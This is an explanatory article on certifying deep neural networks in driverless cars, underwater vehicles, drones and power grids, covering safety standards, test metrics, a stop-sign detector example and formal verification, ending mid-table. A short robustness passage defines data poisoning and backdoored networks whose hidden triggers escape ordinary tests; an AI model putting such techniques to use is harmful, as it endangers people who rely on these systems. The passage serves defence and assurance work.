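# Deep learning in driverless cars, underwater vehicles, drones and power grids, and what certification must cover

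## Where deep learning is used in these machines and what certification means

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written rules. Engineers use it in driverless cars, underwater vehicles, drones and electricity grids, mostly for tasks that nobody has managed to write rules for, such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp post in a camera image. Much of this work is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can cause death, injury, serious damage or the loss of an essential service. Safety-critical products usually need some kind of certification before they enter service. The established methods for checking their software rely on people having written it line by line, which is not how deep learning produces software.

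Deep learning produces a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, and a network that processes images can have millions of them. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers and the procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to them. In reinforcement learning, there are no labelled answers. The network tries actions, often in a simulator, and the procedure makes the actions that earn a reward more likely.

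After training, the weights normally stay fixed. As Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues note in their survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, the network is then an ordinary mathematical function, and the same input gives the same output unless the designers build in randomness. Its behaviour does not change through use on the road or under the sea, only when somebody installs a new version.

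### Four jobs in four settings

A network in one of these machines can perceive, plan, control or advise. Perceiving means turning raw sensor data into a statement about the world, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Planning means choosing what to do next. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) studies a planning network for highway driving. The network takes in 84 numbers describing the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles on each side and the state of the road, and suggests how far to move sideways and whether to speed up or slow down. A controlling network sets the steering angle, the thruster power or the voltage directly.

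An advising network leaves the action to a person. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies experimental networks of this kind for aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, one of these networks gives one of five messages: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A wrong message could still send the pilot towards the other aircraft, with seconds to notice the error.

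The jobs can overlap, and some driving systems use a single network that goes from camera image to planned path. The distinction still matters because it determines which other parts of the system could keep a wrong output from causing harm. A planner may tolerate a perceiving network that loses a pedestrian for a single frame, but a controlling network's output may go straight to the motor.

| Setting | What the network does | What its failure can harm | Can the machine simply stop? | Is a person watching? | Who approves it? |
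|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Finds road users, predicts their movement, picks a path | Passengers and other road users | Usually, but a stop in a live lane is dangerous | Nobody at the wheel; remote staff may help | The maker (US) or a government authority (EU) |
| Underwater vehicle | Recognises objects, plans a route | The vehicle, pipelines, nearby craft | Often it can surface, but not under ice or a structure | Rarely in real time, since radio barely penetrates seawater | Often a classification society |
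| Drone | Spots obstacles and landing places, follows a route | People below, other aircraft | No; it has to land | Usually a remote pilot, sometimes out of sight | An aviation authority, for riskier flights |
| Power grid | Forecasts demand, recommends or sets controls | Supply to homes and hospitals, equipment | No; supply must match demand at every moment | Control-room staff | Usually nobody approves the network itself; the grid operator answers for the result |

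### What certification means

Safety engineers start from hazards. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) defines a hazard for cars as an event or system state that could cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. The main car safety standard, ISO 26262, considers only hazards that come from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards that arise when everything works as built but the system still does not perform well enough. Most neural network errors fall under ISO 21448, because a network can overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat without malfunctioning.

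Whether a given state is dangerous depends on where the machine is, so a safety claim has to specify an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the roads, weather, depth or load. For example, a claim that a car is safe on dry motorways in daylight is not evidence that it is safe on a snowy village street. The term used in car standards is "operational design domain".

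Assurance is the work and the evidence that justify confidence in a safety claim. *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022) describes software assurance as a set of high-quality development processes, plus records showing that the developers followed them. Certification is the formal decision or declaration that a product meets stated requirements. Tambon and colleagues use a definition that requires a third party to give that decision in writing, which is too narrow for the American car market, where manufacturers certify their own cars. A product can have plenty of assurance without being certified, and the value of a certificate depends on the requirements the product had to meet.

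In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles. The road safety agency NHTSA neither approves vehicles nor issues certificates, according to its *OVSC Mission*. Since 1968 it has checked vehicles afterwards. Each year it buys a selection of new cars from dealers and has independent laboratories test them, and a failure can lead to an investigation and a recall. In its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, the agency argues that this system costs less than prior approval and gets new safety technology onto the market faster. Its weakness is that makers can certify compliance only with standards that exist. The agency's 2013 list ran from brake hoses to child seats but had no entry for software that drives the car. NHTSA points out that makers also have a separate duty to keep their products free of safety-related defects, even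 where no standard applies.

Europe uses type approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a government authority certifies that a type of vehicle meets the requirements, usually with the help of a designated test laboratory. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds, declaring that the vehicle matches the approved type. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, so driving software now has its own requirements.

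Aviation authorities examine the engineering more closely. They approve an airliner's design before the aircraft carries passengers, and the applicant must show how the software was developed, with more detail required where a failure would have worse consequences. The European agency EASA has proposed additional guidance for AI.

At sea, classification societies do much of the checking. These private bodies grew out of the marine insurance trade in eighteenth-century London. *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from their international association, IACS, describes the procedure. A society publishes its own rules, reviews a vessel's plans against them, sends surveyors to the shipyard and the sea trials, issues a class certificate and then inspects the vessel periodically. According to the paper, the certificate "should not be construed as a warranty of safety" and attests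 only to compliance with the society's rules.

Some certification rules cover underwater vehicles and others do not. DNV offers classification and certification for autonomous ones under its own rules, according to *Unmanned underwater vehicles*, and Lloyd's Register has a code for unmanned craft that also covers submerged operation. But the new international code for autonomous ships is voluntary and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), so a survey robot falls outside it. The robot may not even count as a vessel. Under the British Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), a committee decides whether a craft is a "vessel" or "equipment". The ministry expects more evidence of safety the further the craft operates from its controller and the less it can communicate.

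Power grids have no close equivalent of a type certificate for a neural network used in forecasting or control. Reliability rules require the company that runs the grid to keep it within its limits, and regulators can audit the company and fine it when it fails to do so. The company is largely free to choose its software, although the EU AI Act classes some of that software as high-risk.

### How engineers assure ordinary software

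Three standards cover most conventional safety software. IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial equipment, ISO 26262 adapts it to cars, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, was developed separately. Each grades software by how much depends on it. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding. ISO 26262 uses levels A to D, with D the most demanding, while DO-178C uses levels A to E, with A the most demanding. At the most demanding levels, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note, the target is about one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or one in about 114,000 years.

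No test programme runs for 114,000 years. Salay and Czarnecki point out that ISO 26262 does not ask developers to measure the error rate of their software at all. It rests on the principle that enough rigour in development will bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Rigour here means, above all, written requirements, code that engineers can trace to those requirements, and tests that cover the decisions in the code. A three-line rule for emergency braking is enough to see how these fit together:

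```
if obstacle_ahead and seconds_to_impact < 1.5:
    brake = FULL
else: brake = driver_pedal
```

The hazard is a car closing on an obstacle while the driver fails to react. The engineers derive from this hazard the requirement that the car shall brake fully when an obstacle is ahead and impact is less than 1.5 seconds away. A second requirement is that the brakes shall follow the pedal in all other cases. The engineers must then trace each requirement to code that carries it out, and each line of code back to a requirement that explains why it is there. If a reviewer found a fourth line that no requirement explained, they would ask the engineers to remove or justify it.

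For the tests, the strictest common measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. DO-178C demands it at level A, and NASA requires it in full for its own safety-critical software. The tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking rule has two conditions, and three tests will do:

- With an obstacle ahead and one second to impact, the car must brake fully.
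- With no obstacle and one second on the clock, it must follow the pedal, which shows that the obstacle condition matters.
- With an obstacle and five seconds left, it must also follow the pedal, which shows that the time condition matters.

If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the test without an obstacle would reveal the mistake. If the threshold were 15 instead of 1.5, the five-second test would reveal it. Three tests can catch so many mistakes because the code treats every time below 1.5 seconds the same way, so one test can represent that whole range.

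### Why this breaks down for a network

The rule above takes `obstacle_ahead` as given. In a driverless car, a neural network may compute that value from a camera image. The three lines are then as easy to certify as before, and the difficulty is in certifying the network that sets the variable.

People understand the requirement "detect pedestrians", but no one has written a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki say this is because rules capture such human concepts only in part, and people need examples to fill in the rest. Partial specifications are possible. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes listing the pedestrian's pose, size, movement and activity, along with lighting, clothing, crowding and how much of the body is hidden, and adding the distance at which detection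 must succeed and how uncertain it may be. Specifying every combination is impossible, and *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, starts from this limit. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) draws the consequence for certification that if perception cannot be fully specified, it cannot be fully verified either.

Salay and Czarnecki reject using training data as the specification, and their reason seems right. A specification covers every case of a certain kind, possibly infinitely many, while a training set contains only particular examples. Cheng and colleagues trained neural networks of several sizes for highway driving on the same data, then computed the highest leftward speed each could output while another vehicle was on the car's left. The maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second across the networks,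 so the shared data did not determine how they would behave in a situation where the wrong move causes a crash.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) takes a more relaxed view. It argues that a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is complete at an abstract level, and that engineers can trace it back to the hazard. They can also write detailed requirements for the data and check the data against them. The paper holds that the standard should therefore drop its demand for a complete specification for perception. This approach keeps the links from hazard to requirement to data, but leaves open how to connect the data to the behaviour of the finished network.

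Tracing is supposed to close that gap, but it doesn't work for a neural network. A reviewer can point at `seconds_to_impact < 1.5` and name the requirement it serves, but can't do the same with one weight among millions, because training sets all the weights together and each plays a small part in many outputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, an EASA report on neural networks in aviation, which describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then mistakenly treats networks as non-deterministic in operation. A fixed network normally gives the same output for the same input, though the reason for believing that output is right is statistical.

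Coverage fails for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues show that it depends on the function each neuron applies. If that function is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, the code contains no branches, and a single test, even a blank image, satisfies MC/DC. Many networks instead use a function called ReLU, which outputs zero when a neuron's sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. This puts a branch in every neuron, so each added neuron doubles the number of possible combinations, and 40 neurons allow up to about a trillion. Cheng and colleagues therefore call coverage intractable for such networks. A more lenient reading of the criterion would require only that each neuron be on in some test and off in another. A modest number of images might achieve that, but they would show only that the neurons switch, not that the network finds pedestrians.

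Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends would still apply, counting the highly recommended ones double.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

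These rough numbers count methods, not how much each method improves safety, and they depend on the two researchers' judgement of which ones apply. Neither row describes a pedestrian detector, which has both problems and presumably does worse.

A network is easier to verify when a complete specification exists. The collision-avoidance networks that Christensen and colleagues study are specified by a table that lists the right advice for each combination of positions and movements on a fine grid. In the full-scale system such tables take up hundreds of gigabytes, but current avionics have only a few hundred megabytes of memory, so engineers train a network to serve as a compressed copy. Christensen and colleagues compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the correct entry for each mismatch in a small table that overrides the network. Their best networks reproduce at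 least 97% of the entries, and with the corrections added the system matches its specification at every point on the grid, which can be confirmed without interpreting the network's weights.

Nobody has such a table for pedestrians, or for most of what a camera or sonar picks up. Christensen and colleagues report that conventional aviation methods have so far worked for a few selected networks, including one that reads runway signs, up to level C, the middle of the five levels. They consider these methods insufficient for levels A and B, where a failure could bring down the aircraft or kill people on board.

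## Why test accuracy does not establish safety

Since nobody can write a complete specification for a pedestrian or sign detector, engineers judge it mainly by examples. They set aside a fixed set of labelled images, train the network on the rest and calculate its test accuracy, the share of the unseen images it gets right. Test accuracy is easy to measure and useful for comparing networks, but a high figure does not show that a car using the network is safe.

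### From accuracy to safety

High test accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise, meaning perform well on new data from the conditions it was trained for. If engineers film one street and put every tenth frame into the test set, each test image will be nearly identical to images in the training set, and a network that has only memorised the street will score well.

Reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time or number of uses, given the mix of situations that occurs in practice (the operational profile). A network can generalise well and still be unreliable. For example, if a network classifies 99% of new images correctly and a car depends on 1,000 of its outputs a day, it will make about ten mistakes daily.

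Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, so it depends on how much harm errors cause as well as how often they occur. Few people would call a detector safe if it failed only once in a million encounters but every failure meant missing a child stepping out from behind a parked car.

A low score doesn't prove danger either. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a simulated country road with only two objects on it, one far away and irrelevant to safety. Nearly all the detectors missed the distant object. They scored badly on the standard metrics and much better on one that took safety into account.

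### Harm with nothing broken

A network that misses a stop sign in fog has not malfunctioned, so the hazard falls under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). ISO calls the cause a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in the performance. A specification might cover fixed stop signs but omit the ones that road workers hold up. A detector that is supposed to work in fog but doesn't has a performance insufficiency. Fog is then a "triggering condition", a circumstance that turns the insufficiency into a hazard.

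ISO lists poor perception of the surroundings and poor tolerance of varying sensor input among the causes of such hazards, and describes them as particularly relevant to machine learning.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It sets no general pass mark because, ISO explains, the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore make its own argument. The document is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard. Work on full standards is at an early stage. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements, as new projects.

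### A stop-sign detector

In January 2025, the British standards body BSI published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). In the example, a network finds traffic signs in video from a car's camera, draws a box around each one and labels it.

Hawkins starts from the vehicle. A safety analysis determines how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, though the example doesn't give the number. Engineers then take into account the camera's frame rate, the car's speed and its braking, and arrive at three requirements for the network:

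- **Detection:** it shall correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- **False alarms:** where there is no stop sign, it shall report none in more than 99% of frames. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this seems to be the meaning.)
- **Position:** it shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Later software can still mishandle an output that meets all three. The car stores detected objects in a database of limited size, so other software has to merge some and discard others. A stop sign that the network detected could be lost at that stage. Software could also apply a sign to the wrong lane.

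The engineers next translate the three requirements into a single number that they can use in training and testing. The network's mean average precision for stop signs, a common score for object detectors, must be at least 0.90. It must stay there across these conditions:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
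| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Hawkins presents the example as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. It is still useful for testing the reasoning, because it sets out every step from missed signs per 1,000 miles to a score on images.

### From frames to signs

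The detection requirement limits missed frames, but the danger to people comes from missed signs, and a car gets many chances to see each sign. A car travelling at 16 metres per second (about 36 mph), with a camera that records 8 frames per second, moves 2 metres between frames, so it gets 40 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. With gentle braking, at 3.2 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop, which leaves the first 20 frames to detect the sign.

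If errors in different frames are independent, the network has a 0.05²⁰ chance of missing the sign in all 20 frames, or about 1 in 10²⁶, which is too small to matter in practice. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the network detects a given sign either in every frame or in none, the chance is 0.05, or one sign in 20. Many cases lie in between. For example, 1% of signs might be so faded that the network never detects them, while it misses the others independently in about 4% of frames. The last column below assumes that the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles.

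| How the errors fall | Correct frames | Signs missed in all 20 frames | Missed per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 95% | About 1 in 10²⁶ | Practically none |
| 1% of signs never seen, the rest missed independently | 95% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Each sign always seen or never seen | 95% | 1 in 20 | 10 |

All three detectors meet the requirement. In the middle row, almost all the risk comes from the faded signs. More training on clean signs would raise the frame score but not change the number of missed signs.

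Which row applies depends on what causes the errors, as *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) explains. Its example is a car waiting to turn left across traffic, whose network misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. The paper argues that each frame's error can count as independent if rain or snow interferes with the sensor, but that the error persists from frame to frame if the oncoming vehicle has an awkwardly reflective surface. Faded paint, a branch across the sign and low sun all seem closer to the reflective surface than to the rain, so it would be a mistake to assume that errors on a stop sign are independent without measuring them.

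Runs of misses matter because of how the rest of the car uses detections. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches another that has stopped ahead. The tracking software drops the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more lead to a crash. The same 14 misses scattered over the approach might do no harm. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did, and a car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

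A detector can also be right in most frames and still detect some signs too late. Suppose each sign appears in 40 frames. The detector sees most signs in all 40, but it misses one sign in 15 for the first 30 frames and finds it only in the last 20 metres. It is right in 95% of frames, but at each late sign the car has to brake twice as hard as planned or run the sign.

Correlation between frames also makes the test less informative. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the measured miss rate. With misses in 50 of 1,000 frames, their formula gives an upper bound of about 6.8% at 99% confidence. If those 1,000 frames show only 40 signs, with 25 frames each, and all the misses come from two of the signs, the sample is effectively 40 signs and the bound rises to about 14%. Counting approaches to signs instead of frames would avoid this problem and measure the quantity that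 the vehicle-level limit restricts.

### Evidence from repeated tries

Recent tests of general-purpose AI models show that single-try accuracy can be far from consistent performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

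On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The average for the five fell to 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time and half from questions it sometimes got right.

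Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on a single try, but its errors clustered on particular questions. If the errors had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right in only 49% of groups, but it did so in 80.5%. Extra tries therefore helped little. Four tries at a question produced at least one right answer 97.0% of the time, whereas with independent errors all four would have failed in only about four cases per million.

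These models are not vehicle software, and the figures don't transfer to a sign detector. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, and most of the picture questions used generated images. The repeated tries also used the same image, whereas a car's view changes as it gets closer, which should help. Still, about 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, often about positions, directions or counts. Greater reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. Anyone who treats 20 frames as 20 independent chances to see a stop sign should have to show with data that they are independent.

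### What average precision leaves out

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes the several measures that mean average precision combines. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real objects. A report counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the usual threshold is 0.5 or 0.7.

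A detector also attaches a confidence to each report. If engineers lower the confidence it needs before the car believes a report, recall goes up, but precision usually goes down because more false alarms get through. Average precision sums up this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Here R is recall and P(R) is the precision at that recall. A perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over all object classes.

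An average precision of 0.90 does not show that a detector misses few enough stop signs. Suppose a detector gives no false alarms and finds the sign in 90% of frames, but cannot find it in the other 10% at any confidence setting. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes, although it misses twice as many frames as the detection requirement allows. Because precision cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.90 does guarantee a recall of at least 90% at some confidence setting, but it doesn't determine the recall at the setting the car uses.

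Averaging over classes would make the problem worse, because a high mean can hide complete failure on one class. With 43 classes of sign, a detector that scored 0.93 on 42 of them and zero on stop signs would have a mean of 0.91. Hawkins avoids this problem by setting the requirement for stop signs alone.

A detection can also count as correct without meeting the position requirement. Suppose a stop sign 80 metres away appears as 10 by 10 pixels, and the network draws a box of 11 by 11 pixels around it. The overlap is 100/121, or 0.83, so the detection counts as correct. But software that judged distance from the box's size would place the sign at about 73 metres, an error of 7 metres when the requirement allows 1.2.

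Hawkins acknowledges that the threshold of 0.90 needs a justification, and asks engineers to show that an overlap too poor for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This seems to be the wrong way round, because it would show that the score is not too strict. For safety, engineers need to show that any position error above 1.2 metres makes the network fail the score, and the 11-pixel box is a counterexample. The composite score is reasonable for choosing between candidate networks, but a certifier should want the three limits checked separately, at the confidence setting the car will use.

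Even then, each limit treats all errors of one kind alike. Suppose the network places an 8-metre truck ahead either 2 metres too close or 2 metres too far away. The overlap along its length is 6/10 in both cases, but the first error makes the car brake early, while the second leaves it 2 metres less room than it calculated. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that penalises boxes that leave the near side of an object uncovered. They compared detectors' scores with collision rates in simulated driving. The correlation had a strength of 0.925 for a combined score that includes this penalty and 0.699 for mAP. They designed the safety score themselves, and a correlation across detectors doesn't predict how many collisions any one of them will cause, but the result is good evidence that mAP is a poor guide to which detector is safer. They also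 trained a driving network to give more weight to the near side of objects, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

Other researchers weight errors by their likely consequences. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply how urgently the car needs to notice an object by how bad a collision with it would be, and count the worst case 16 times as heavily as an ordinary one, a weight based on judgement rather than measurement. Salay and colleagues prefer to count only errors that could lead to a crash, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres while waiting to turn left, and to keep a separate count for each condition that affects perception. This takes more work, but each count then has a known connection to a hazard. There is no agreed choice between these approaches yet. According to the German standards body DIN, ISO has been preparing a technical report on the question, *Methods and metrics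 for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, only since June 2026, along with a companion report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples.

### German images for British roads

A test score also depends on the images used to train and test the model. In the BSI example, the car is meant to drive in Britain, but the roughly 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign come from German roads. The engineers set aside 20% of each class for internal testing and removed signs that Britain doesn't use. They accepted images from a different camera than the car's because its performance was comparable and its resolution identical.

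Removing German signs doesn't add the British road conditions that German images lack. British traffic keeps to the left, so signs usually stand on the other side of the road, against different backgrounds. German and British stop signs look much the same, so the effect on this sign may be small, but a test on German images cannot show whether it is.

The mix of test images affects the results even when every image is realistic. A stop sign detector might find 95% of signs and give a false alarm in 1% of frames without one. If half the test images contain a stop sign, its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is about 99%. If only one frame in 100 on the road contains a stop sign, the same detector produces 95 correct reports and 99 false ones in 10,000 frames, and its precision drops to 49%. Hawkins balances the classes for training but warns against balancing the final verification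 data.

Average accuracy can hide poor performance in particular conditions. If 4% of frames are foggy and the network finds none of the signs in those frames but 99% of the signs in the rest, its overall rate is still 95%. Hawkins guards against this by requiring the network to reach the score across the whole table of conditions, but that needs a lot of data. The table allows 1,728 combinations, so 52,000 images spread evenly over these and the 43 classes would give less than one image per class in each combination. Some combinations can't occur in practice, but many of the others would still have few images or none.

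The engineers found too few images of heavy rain. They filled gaps in the data with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare, and checked samples of the AI's output. This is sensible when real images are hard to get, but a network may learn to cope with artificial rain and still fail in real rain. Testing it on rain generated the same way would not reveal the problem.

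For the final check, people who had not worked on the network assembled a separate set of images, including extra images at the extremes of the table and difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. Fog was the main worry, so the engineers added artificial haze to images to imitate it and increased the haze until the network failed, using a method that combines testing with formal verification. The chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

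That level is a setting for distorting images. Before it can support a claim about fog, somebody has to work out what visibility distance it corresponds to and whether "high" fog in the table lies above or below it. The stated aim was a detector at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but a haze score includes no measurement of human drivers. Hawkins suggests that if the detector is too weak, the engineers could restrict the car to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a way to measure the fog around it.

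## Robustness and what can be proved about a network

A network is robust if its output stays correct when something disturbs its input within stated bounds. The haze test on the stop-sign network measured one kind of robustness. For some networks, engineers can also prove mathematically that no disturbance within the bounds will cause a wrong output. Such proofs work well for small control networks but much less well for networks that interpret camera images.

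### Robustness around one input

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define robustness around a single input x. A network is robust at x, up to a disturbance δ, if it gives every nearby input x′ the same label:

label(x′) = label(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every i

Each xᵢ is one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. If δ is 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, every pixel may become up to two steps lighter or darker, independently of the others. The definition only requires the label to stay the same, so a network that labels every input a stop sign is robust. Safety also requires the label at x to be correct.

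Natural disturbances such as fog, blur and sensor noise aren't aimed at the network, so the main concern is how often they cause a harmful error. But an attacker looks for the worst case. If one noise pattern in a billion makes a detector miss a stop sign, random noise will almost never produce it, but an attacker only has to find it once. Natural disturbances can still be harder to describe mathematically. Heavy fog changes nearly every pixel by far more than a small δ, while most patterns within that bound are speckle that no weather produces.

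An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the network gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant difference. The alteration can be speckle, but it can also be a spatial distortion, as in Huang's example of a handwritten 0 that a network then reads as a 2.

Huang lists data poisoning and backdoors as separate problems. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the network learns the wrong behaviour. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern the attacker chose. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so test accuracy can remain high. A proof that the network is robust within δ of those images will also miss a trigger that changes an image by more than δ. Protection against both problems therefore depends partly on controlling who can change the data and the network.

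### Searching for failures and proving there are none

Huang distinguishes falsification, which searches for an input on which the network fails, from verification, which tries to show that no such input exists. One failure disproves a property, but even a million passed tests don't prove it, because the network could still fail on an untested input. Tests on randomly drawn inputs can support a claim about how often the network fails, but not a claim that it never does.

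Earlier certification work on collision avoidance for aircraft included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider these insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a network with continuous inputs. If a network has five inputs, 1.5 million single tests spread evenly would cover only about 17 values of each.

A very small network is enough to show how tests can miss a failure. Suppose it takes two sensor readings, x1 and x2, and decides whether there is an obstacle ahead. It has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and an output y:

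```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 2)
y  = 1.6 − h1 − h2
```

The network reports an obstacle if y is above 0 and a clear path otherwise. When there really is an obstacle, both sensors should read 1, but they can be somewhat off. An engineer might run these four tests:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | obstacle |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.5 | obstacle |
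| 1.0 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | obstacle |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | obstacle |

The tests include every combination of neurons being on and off, and the network passes all of them. But if the sensors read 1.9 and 1.0, both neurons are on, just as in the first test, and each outputs 0.9, so y is −0.2 and the network reports a clear path. One test can't represent a whole range here, as it can for the emergency braking rule, because y still varies within each combination.

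Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to statement coverage in ordinary software, which checks that at least one test runs each line of code. The first test in the table already gives the small network 100% coverage. Real networks are harder to cover. *DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced the measure, reports that 10,000 test images of handwritten digits switched on between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Coverage can reveal parts of a network that a test set never uses, but it doesn't show that the outputs are right. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found only a weak link between coverage and robustness.

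Researchers have since proposed finer measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares six, including one that divides each neuron's range of values into sections and counts how many the tests reach. For the small network, it would show that the four tests had barely changed the neurons' values. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes other measures that track behaviour across several layers. These measures can help engineers decide what to test next, but any finite set of tests leaves untested inputs between the tested ones.

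### Turning a network into constraints

Formal verification checks all the inputs in a range at once. Suppose the small network must report an obstacle whenever both readings are within 0.5 of 1. The engineer describes the network and the permitted readings as a set of constraints, adds the constraint that the network does not report an obstacle, and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the network meets the requirement for every permitted reading.

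The difficulty is that max(0, z) is not linear, and these solvers need linear constraints. Huang shows how to get around this with a switch and a large constant M. For a neuron with incoming sum z and output h, let the switch s be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Four constraints then describe the neuron exactly:

- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ z + M(1 − s)
- h ≤ M·s

If s is 1, the first and third constraints force h to equal z. If s is 0, the second and fourth force h to be 0. M only has to be larger than any value the neuron can reach, and 10 is plenty here. The whole problem looks like this:

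```
Neuron 1:          h1 ≥ x1 − x2
                   h1 ≥ 0
                   h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 10(1 − s1)
                   h1 ≤ 10 s1
Neuron 2:          h2 ≥ x1 + x2 − 2
                   h2 ≥ 0
                   h2 ≤ x1 + x2 − 2 + 10(1 − s2)
                   h2 ≤ 10 s2
Switches:          s1 and s2 are each 0 or 1
Output:            y = 1.6 − h1 − h2
Input bounds:      0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.5
                   0.5 ≤ x2 ≤ 1.5
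Negated property:  y ≤ 0
```

Two switches give four cases. Within each case everything is linear, so it is easy to find the smallest possible y:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y equals | Smallest y | Reached at (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 1.6 | 1.6 | any permitted point |
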